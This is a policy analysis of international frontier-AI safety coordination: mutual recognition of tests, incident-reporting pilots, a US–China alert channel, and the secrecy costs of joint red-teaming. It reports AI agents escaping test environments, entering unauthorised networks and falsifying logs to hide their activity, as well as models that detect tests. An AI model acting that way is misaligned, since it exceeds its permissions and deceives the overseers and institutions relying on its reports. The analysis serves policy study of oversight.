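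Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy, suggested an intermediate step. Some regulators run "sandboxes", in which a company tries out a product under supervision before releasing it widely. Gill's office proposes linking these across borders so that regulators can run pilots together and share the evidence. Sandboxes suit hospital tools better than frontier models, but linking them would give regulators some practice in interpreting each other's results.

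### Accepting another country's test

Under mutual recognition, Costa Rica's eventual aim, a country accepts another country's test report, on stated conditions, in place of running its own test. Nothing of the kind exists yet for frontier models. Suppose that Kenya wants to let public hospitals use a new model, and that Japan's institute already plans to test it. The arrangement might work like this:

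1. The two governments agree on what it covers, for instance whether the model helps with cyberattacks and whether users can talk it out of its safeguards.
2. They settle the method: the tasks, the number of attempts, the testers' access to the model and the contents of the report.
3. Each government checks that the other's testers are competent. Both institutes might test a model that is already public and see whether their results agree.
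4. Japan's institute tests the new model. Its report names the exact version and settings and lists whatever the testers left out.
5. Kenya's institute checks the report against the agreed conditions. The hospitals must be getting the same version with the same safeguards, the report must be recent, and no later incident may cast doubt on it. If these conditions hold, Kenya accepts the results and tests only what is missing, such as the model's behaviour in Swahili.
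6. Kenya's health ministry decides whether hospitals may use the model. It has accepted Japan's evidence, but it can still reach a different decision.
7. If the developer changes the model, or Japan finds a new fault, Japan tells Kenya, which can suspend its acceptance.

Japan would accept Kenya's Swahili results on the same terms, which is what makes the recognition mutual.

Governments have accepted one another's chemical safety tests since 1981 under an OECD system. A company that tests a substance by agreed methods, in a laboratory that its government inspects, doesn't have to repeat the test for the other participating countries. Officials from those countries periodically check the inspectors. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the substance. Several countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore, have joined.

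A chemical stays the same after it is tested, but a developer can update a model overnight or give it different safeguards in different markets. A report on a model would therefore need to expire soon, and the developer would have to tell the testers about changes. Otherwise Kenya's hospitals could rely on a careful test of a model they no longer use.

The Common Criteria arrangement in computer security is a closer precedent. Its more than 30 member countries accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, so a country can benefit without running a laboratory. But since 2014 recognition across the whole group has mostly been limited to certificates based on modest levels of scrutiny, and a government can refuse a certificate on grounds of national security. Recognition of AI tests would probably be limited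 in a similar way. Governments might accept each other's routine results fairly soon but still run their own tests of whether a model can attack a power grid.

### Singapore's pilot for incident reports

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore proposed a similar approach to incidents at an online meeting on 28 October 2026. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, held the meeting to follow up their September call for control of frontier models. Leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission took part, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

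Wong wanted to start without an "elaborate new international architecture". Small groups of interested countries from different regions would develop practical tools, and others could choose whether to adopt them. For incident reports, the participants would first agree on categories and what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange reports securely, and see what went wrong in practice before considering anything larger.

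The most useful part of the idea is that governments and businesses that use frontier models would report incidents. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of these models comes from their developers, although users also run into serious failures and near misses. For example, an AI agent in a tax office might delete records that nobody asked it to touch, and staff might restore them from a backup the same afternoon. There may be no law requiring a report. The developer might see only one complaint, while five other tax offices are about to give the same agent the same permissions. Those offices, which may well be in other countries, would benefit from hearing about the incident.

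Reports from users have limits too. A tax office often can't tell whether the model was at fault or its own staff had set it up badly. Users also wouldn't know about a model that escaped during a laboratory test, the case that most worried the scientists behind the October letter. The pilot would supplement their registry of containment failures but couldn't replace it. Wong, like Walsh, took aviation as his model, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

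Finland and Norway announced in a joint statement that interested countries would continue at expert level. The response was polite, but EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) pointed out that the two governments set no timetable and did not announce that anyone had accepted the pilot. Participants could build on the OECD's common reporting framework. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann considers coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most important infrastructure to build now, and the framework could grow into an international response centre. This would still create a central body, but governments would have tried out its work before founding it.

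### What smaller states would gain

Singapore has a clear interest in linking national institutes. It has six million people and an AI safety institute, but no frontier developer. Speaking from the perspective of a small state, Teo (2026) noted in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* that the Forum of Small States, which Singapore convenes at the UN, has about 108 members. Few of them could pay for anything like Britain's institute. If one country runs a good test and nine others accept the result, those nine can spend their money on questions the test didn't cover.

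Language is the most obvious of those questions. Costa Rica's representative told the Dialogue that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text, and that AI training and evaluation cover only a fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. She wanted tests to include regional variants of Spanish, as well as Portuguese, Indigenous and Creole languages. Translated tests from a central laboratory would probably miss the street name of a local drug or an insult that has started riots. A local tester would think of both, so small countries can contribute knowledge that the large institutes lack.

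They also want some influence over what gets tested. The Costa Rican representative argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." She put the American share of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at about 75%, and China's at 15%. Countries with that much equipment have more influence over which risks and languages testers measure, and whose certificates count. In the Network, by contrast, Singapore has helped lead a joint exercise and Kenya has taken part in one.

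The Strategic Foresight Group thinks countries that build no frontier models can still influence how developers deploy AI if they control large markets, public purchasing, investment or energy, an approach it calls "demand-side governance". A developer could ignore a demand from Singapore alone, but would find it much harder to ignore thirty governments that all required the same test report before buying, and it could satisfy all thirty with one test. Shared formats would therefore give buyers more leverage and reduce the cost of compliance. The weakness is that each government would have to refuse a very good model if the report was missing, even though its neighbours might already be using that model.

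Countries need local capacity even when they have access to other countries' evidence. A government without its own engineers couldn't judge whether Japan's report deserved recognition and would have to take it on trust. At the New Delhi meeting summarised by Digital Watch, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency able to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank recommended red-team exercises with large technology companies, from which poorer countries could learn to defend themselves. ASEAN has set up an AI safety network to develop national capacity and regional coordination together.

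### The absent rival

Critics can fairly object that a network of mostly friendly countries leaves out China, the rival whose models matter most to the United States and its allies. Members would check one another's models while Chinese developers worked outside the network. China could make the same complaint about American developers.

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so any institute can download and test those models without an invitation. The institute's report can follow the same format as a report on an American model, and Chinese researchers can check the results. Such tests don't cover unreleased models or security inside a Chinese laboratory, where the most serious failures might begin.

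Countries can also adopt common formats without joining the same group. China has started its own initiative to pool evaluation methods, and the two groups could use the same incident categories or report template. Scientists could arrange much of this. Singapore already convenes an exchange of researchers, developers and governments, which produced an agreed list of research priorities with contributions from both Chinese and American scientists.

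British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" in drawing up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He said this would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. At the Paris meeting he offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, Libnanews reported. Britain has a respectable record in this kind of diplomacy, since it persuaded both the United States and China to sign the declaration at its 2023 summit.

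Linked institutes do not need a single set of standards, and Burnham may not be able to get one. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Britain's neutrality is also questionable, because it is an American ally and its institute relies on American companies for early access to models. Those companies withheld it for a time at Washington's request. Beijing might accept British test methods that it could check for itself, but it has less reason to let Britain decide whose results count.

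### When a government changes course

The same episode also supports the objection that voluntary links last only as long as governments want them. An election or a new minister can end cooperation without anyone breaking a treaty. The United States was the Network's first chair but within months was absent from a joint exercise, although the Australian page gives no reason for the absence.

Governments withdraw from treaties as well as from voluntary networks, so a treaty offers less protection than critics of voluntary links suppose. The Network kept working when the United States reduced its role. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the multilingual exercise, and anyone can still use the method. The work might have stopped if it had depended on one American-funded headquarters. Spreading leadership and copies of the test tools among several countries makes the loss of any one member less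 disruptive.

Governments can also make the links harder to drop by writing them into domestic rules. If a country's purchasing law required a test report in the common format, officials and suppliers would come to depend on it, and a new minister would have to change the law to remove the requirement. Signatories to the September call go somewhat further, seeing linked institutes as a start on something more permanent. They want countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and they ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

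Purchasing law can't protect access to models that aren't on sale yet. That access depends on the developer and its home government, and either can easily withdraw it. Warnings would also be most useful for unreleased models, because the developer can still fix a fault before anyone outside the company relies on the model.

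## The case for national control plus an alert channel

The least ambitious plan leaves each government to write its own rules, test its own country's models and investigate its own failures. Governments would use an alert channel to share only information that might keep an accident from becoming a crisis. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, so the plan has some backing from the two countries that build most frontier models. The channel isn't working yet.

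### Why rivals might share only a warning

Joint red-teaming would expose capabilities, as Shoker and colleagues conceded, so it might also show who is ahead. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has much reason to let the other measure that gap. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" in May, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

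A warning reveals much less. Suppose an American company's AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Washington can tell Beijing which network it entered, when it got in and that nobody ordered it to, without describing how the company trained the model. The warning does reveal that an American model can break into that hospital, but the hospital's engineers would probably find that out anyway. If a model escapes its controls but stays inside the laboratory, nobody outside knows about it, so reporting it would reveal something new. For this reason, a narrow channel would leave out most near misses.

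Supporters of national control also worry that some countries will sign international rules and then break them. A country that keeps to an agreed limit falls behind one that cheats, and outsiders have no reliable way to inspect a training run. This is a good argument against limits on development, but a much weaker one against the incident registry in the scientists' October letter, because reporting an escape hurts a company's reputation somewhat but doesn't reduce its computing power.

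National regulators can also move faster than a large international body. The Indian Express reports that TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a guide to deploying AI agents safely in July and opened consultation on a second guide, about developing them, on 18 September. A body of 193 states would be unlikely to do the same in one summer. But neither guide is a binding standard, and the speed advantage over treaties would be smaller if the comparison used national laws instead.

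The best argument for a narrow channel is that rivals can use it without trusting each other's intentions, and they would want reassurance after an AI incident at least as much as allies would. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

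The plan does little for countries outside the alert channel. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia would have received no alert through a channel between Washington and Beijing. Governments could add more channels, but connecting every pair of UN members would take more than 18,000, which is a decent argument for sending alerts through a central hub instead.

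### The American position

President Trump wants no international rules for AI. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed careful management.

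The White House press pool heard Trump oppose "robust" regulation rather than "globalist" regulation, and Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) carried that version. Only the "globalist" wording would leave room for strict American rules. His domestic policy fits either version.

That policy rests largely on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Its commitments concern how companies govern themselves, so officials would still need a quick way to learn of incidents they should tell Beijing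 about.

Washington cooperates on AI security with governments it chooses. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. But even close partners have limited claims on American models. Washington delayed early access to them for Britain's institute.

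The channel with China is an exception to this preference for friendly countries. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If Chan is right, American support for the channel depends partly on that confidence, which one very good Chinese model could weaken.

### The Chinese position

China asks for more cooperation than the United States does. In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). At the White House on 24 September, he said both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control (Financial Express, *US-China talks*). He repeated the point in Shenzhen in November and asked for closer coordination against safety risks, according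 to a Xinhua report in Global Times (2026).

China practises national control at home and has taken it further than Washington has. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that a company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may need a security assessment and an official filing before launch, and that regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. TC260's latest safety framework also covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. No independent evaluator has a continuing right to work inside a Chinese laboratory while it trains a model.

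The Chinese rules are weakest on models whose weights anyone can download. Zhao said publishing the weights may not count as providing a service to the public, and the developer can't easily withdraw copies afterwards. If one of those copies caused damage in Texas, the Chinese government might know no more about it than the US government.

Beijing objects to measures that would hold back its developers. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the rules affect Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad. Chinese officials can reasonably complain that Washington wants their help with safety while it tries to keep their companies behind.

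On 14 September Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about calls to slow frontier development, and about a claim by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. This reply is easy to overread, and Zhao takes it as an answer to Amodei's framing rather than a position on any particular way of slowing down. Amodei had combined slower development with blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation (using one model's outputs to train another), so Beijing had to judge the safety proposal and the competitive disadvantage together.

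Xi's appeals are about as general as Trump's refusals. He has not publicly offered foreign testers access to Chinese models, and the foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Shared rules would also give China a say it lacks in American-led groups. The concern about human control may still be sincere, but American negotiators have little evidence to judge it by.

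### Existing law and ordinary engineering

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also sees no need for new rules, but that is because Europe already has the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

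This is a better basis for relying on national control than a voluntary accord. But the Act mainly reaches companies that put their models on the European market. An agent that escaped from an in-house test in California could damage a hospital in Lyon before anyone in Brussels had heard of the model. The Act also gives the Commission no quick way to tell Beijing that a European system has gone wrong in China.

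Yann LeCun objects that the recent incidents were engineering failures. If he is right, the remedies are familiar: better isolation for tests, fewer permissions for agents, and penalties for companies that neglect either. National regulators and courts can demand all of this without waiting for a treaty.

The July intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, supports LeCun in part, because it began in a safety exercise whose barriers should have held. But nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models took part, and they tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. Engineers don't usually have to design test environments for software that tampers with the evidence. Doing so is harder than LeCun's phrase suggests, though the incident doesn't prove that the risk is existential.

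An alert channel would be useful whether an incident was caused by a careless engineer or a deceptive model. In either case, officials in Beijing who saw an American AI agent inside a power company's computer systems would suspect an attack.

### From the Beijing summit to Miami

The current talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, two years after American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva. Lawder reported that the delegations discussed guardrails and planned a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. This was a sensible place to start, because neither government wants a criminal gang to have such a model. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*,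 the American-based editors' introduction to the specialists' views was more cautious, referring to the new channels' "uncertain promise".

Bessent and Chinese officials took up the subject again over the weekend that ended on 20 September. The American side proposed that each government notify the other of certain national security incidents involving AI. Bessent called the talks "very successful", while the Xinhua summary in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was "candid, in-depth and constructive". (In diplomatic language, "candid" often means that people disagreed.)

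Trump and Xi agreed on the outline in Washington that week, and the White House published it late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It included a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

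The two governments used different names for the same arrangement. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference may be trivial, but Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026) reported that the American term is for "applicable technologies", without saying which those are. A mediocre model can shut down a water plant, and officials shouldn't have to debate whether it is super intelligent before they use the channel.

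In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent went further than the September text. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted exchanges on keeping human judgement in command. Each country would still test its own models, so this falls well short of joint red-teaming. It could still be useful, for instance if Chinese testers had found a good way to tell whether a model was behaving better because it had detected the test. China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention testing.

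Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rules. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government put this in a written statement. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise covering other military action would be an advance if both sides wrote it down.

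It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had announced no separate date, and neither appears to have announced a session since. They may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as that round, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had told VOA that the realistic aim was to start discussing how each country saw the risks. The leaders may have done that, but they announced no staff or threshold for the channel.

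The next opportunity is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at a Trump family resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). In September Trump and Xi intended to attend each other's summits, according to the White House text excerpted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump later told Fox News he and Xi would meet in Miami. On 4 December he said only that China and Russia would have some form of representation, according to the Greek news site MyPortal.

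The summit is unlikely to do much about AI. Sources quoted in Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, said Washington had thinned out the G20 agenda and saw Miami largely as a setting for a Trump–Xi meeting. The two leaders also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. If they find time for AI, naming an office at each end of the channel would be more useful than another statement of principle.

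### How an alert would travel

Public statements don't describe the procedure, but specialists have suggested several parts of it. Suppose an American company is testing an agent, and the agent gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu.

1. **Detection.** An engineer at the company notices unexpected traffic to a Chinese address and stops the test. If the agent has altered the logs, the hospital may notice first.
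2. **Report to the government.** The company tells an agency in Washington. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to do this.
3. **Threshold.** Officials decide whether to tell Beijing. Triolo thinks an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. On Triolo's test Washington sends a message at once; on Chan's it may wait to see what breaks. The governments haven't published a threshold.
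4. **Message.** A duty officer tells Beijing what the agent entered, when, whether it is still running and that nobody ordered the intrusion. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The governments haven't said who would staff the line.
5. **Acknowledgement.** Beijing confirms that it has the message and names a technical contact. This doesn't mean that it accepts the American explanation. There is no public rule on how quickly it must reply.
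6. **Follow-up.** Washington reports that the agent has stopped and sends what the hospital needs to clean its systems. Later the two sides compare accounts of the cause. The governments haven't said whether either would owe the other any of this.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short undated paper, supplies some of the missing numbers. A government would report an incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000, or breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Within 48 hours, it would send the model's documentation and a summary of the failure, the damage, the containment status and the next steps. Developers from both countries would review the reports together. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

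These numbers need revising. A single death wouldn't count, but an afternoon's outage at a large online shop easily could. Two days is also far too long to wait if Beijing thinks it is under attack. The proposal would work better with two messages: a brief alert within an hour or so, when the sender knows very little, and a fuller report once engineers understand the cause.

Either message could be a lie. A government that had ordered an attack might call it an accident to delay the response, and the recipient would know this. The sender therefore needs to include details the recipient can check, such as the addresses the agent is using and the time it will stop. If the traffic ends when Washington said it would, Beijing has some reason to believe the rest of the message.

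### Three older alert systems

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in Geneva in June 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to get through. The hotline was originally a text link. Leaders send a message when they think there is an emergency; nothing triggers one automatically. They used the line during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, among other crises. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why US aircraft were heading for the area. A government would use an AI alert in much the same way, to explain something alarming before the other side misinterpreted it.

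The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, mostly handle routine messages. Treaties and other agreements specify which events require a message, such as a planned test of a long-range missile. Staff in both capitals work around the clock. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Governments have also used the link for cyber incidents. In October 2016, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the US election.

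The AI channel could copy this routine, because staff who hear from their counterparts only in a disaster won't know whether the message is genuine or whom to call back. Washington and Beijing could start with regular test messages and then give notice of large cyber exercises, which reveals little. The same staff could also discuss the testing practices that Bessent wants to exchange.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The state can tell affected countries directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the warning on. Japan began reporting to the agency within hours of the Fukushima accident in 2011. But when monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive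 ruthenium in 2017, no government admitted to being the source. Scientists traced it to Russia, which denied responsibility.

The ruthenium case is worrying for AI because Europe had detectors for ruthenium, while an AI agent that has copied files from a ministry may leave nothing a neighbouring country would recognise. The convention does deal with Australia's problem, since one message to the IAEA can reach every member. A similar office for AI could be very small, and governments could keep all their powers over testing and regulation.

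An alert channel with China would also have to keep working during disputes over other issues. China's military declined an American call during the 2023 balloon crisis. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, meetings under a 1998 US–China agreement on military safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. Governments like to cancel talks in protest because it is visible and does them little harm. Washington and Beijing could keep the alert channel separate from the AI dialogue, so that either could leave the talks and still respond to alerts.

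## Can states test each other's models without losing secrets?

A joint test requires a government to let foreign engineers look for faults in a model that may be among its country's most valuable products, while an alert channel only requires it to admit that something has gone wrong. What a rival could learn from a joint test depends mostly on how much access the testers get.

### What testers may be given

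Testers need at least black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer would. This is enough to show whether users can get around the model's refusals, whether it behaves worse in Swahili and roughly how good it is at a given task. It is a poor way to find abilities that the model hasn't shown. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, acknowledge that frontier models are too large for prompting to uncover everything they can do. They still recommend red-teaming between states because it shows what a model can do while revealing less about how the developer built it. Governments could start with private exercises resembling diplomatic war games and, if trust grew, exchange test prompts and questionnaires about their data sets.

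Testers may also see the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can reveal that the model has noticed the test or is planning to cheat. But it also gives a rival worked solutions to hard problems, which are more useful than bare answers for training another model.

The next level is a version without safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that block the requests or the answers. If the ordinary version refuses to help a tester break into a power company's network, the tester learns very little about the model's skill. The version without safeguards shows what a criminal could do after getting past them. But a rival could also obtain a working attack from it, so the developer would want to control every answer the model gave.

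White-box access lets testers inspect the model's weights and internal activity. They can look for signs that it recognises a test, search for hidden triggers planted during training, or retrain it briefly to check for concealed abilities. A rival that copied the weights could run the model, remove its safeguards and build on it, and the developer could never get the copy back. The host can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own machine and running the visitors' tests itself, but the visitors must then trust it to run the tests properly.

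A sensible agreement would therefore base the level of access on what is being tested. Black-box access is enough to test whether a model refuses harmful requests in Swahili. To check a developer's claim that its model can't help anyone attack a power grid, testers need a version without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a foreign institute already has white-box access to it and can remove the safeguards itself.

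### Answers as training data

Even black-box access, which doesn't reveal how a model works, can let a rival copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers that hid where requests came from, and bought subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies also claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude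 Fable 5, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. This discrepancy is a reason to treat the details with some caution, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). But its spokesperson mostly defended distillation as a common, neutral technique, and said American companies had disclosed using it on Chinese models. The American agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate. The two governments therefore seem to disagree more about when copying becomes theft than about whether companies copy one another. The ministry also accused Washington of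 using security agencies to intervene in ordinary commerce, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, and Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

Despite the dispute, the two governments held their AI talks later that month. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, thought distillation could be discussed at later meetings (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

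A joint test would produce much less material than the alleged campaigns. If visitors set 500 tasks, the model tries each one ten times, and each attempt produces 10,000 tokens, the visitors would have 50 million tokens, a twentieth of one billion. Long tasks for AI agents produce far more, so an agreement should cap tokens as well as attempts. A cap is less helpful for answers about dangerous subjects, where one page could be worth stealing, so those answers should stay in the test room.

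Defences against copying create a different problem for testers. American companies can give suspected copiers altered answers, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). So a Chinese institute testing an American model over the internet couldn't be sure it was getting the same model as everyone else. Rivals would need to test in a place where both could check which model was running.

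### Which work is safest to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of work. Verification means confirming or refuting a claim about a model or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures, such as an agreed definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software, and evaluations include benchmarks and red-teaming.

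For each area, they ask whether the work would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. They rate none of these risks above "moderate" in any area.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
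| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise rivals to avoid the harder two. The ratings are their own judgements and leave out the benefits of cooperation. None of them listed an affiliation with a Chinese institution, so officials in Beijing might rank the areas differently. Protocols rate as safest partly because people can write them without access to a model, but such work would find very few faults.

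States are cautious about testing dangerous capabilities together because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing this can also improve a rival's product. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. A precise score for a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill a target.

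The tasks themselves may contain secrets. Testing whether a model could attack a country's power grid requires knowing how to attack one, and a realistic test might show a rival where the country's actual grid is weak. Joint testing may also require giving the partner privileged access to the model and the computers running it. Bucknall and colleagues think this creates more opportunities for harm than sharing a benchmark does, though they doubt that a partner could exploit them completely undetected.

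Rivals could start with less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. They could also limit what each side can observe. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory using certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before it takes off or supply its own. A joint AI test could similarly use equipment that both sides have examined and that can record only what they have agreed to share.

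### Washington's hold on British testing

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a small group of approved partners on 1 September 2026, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) didn't get access, even though the UK is a close ally of the United States. The model has relaxed safeguards, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, so it is close to the kind of version that testers most want and governments most want to control. IT Pro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

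*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations had access to the model and that it was working with the US government to include international partners. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reports that AISI wrote in a published letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

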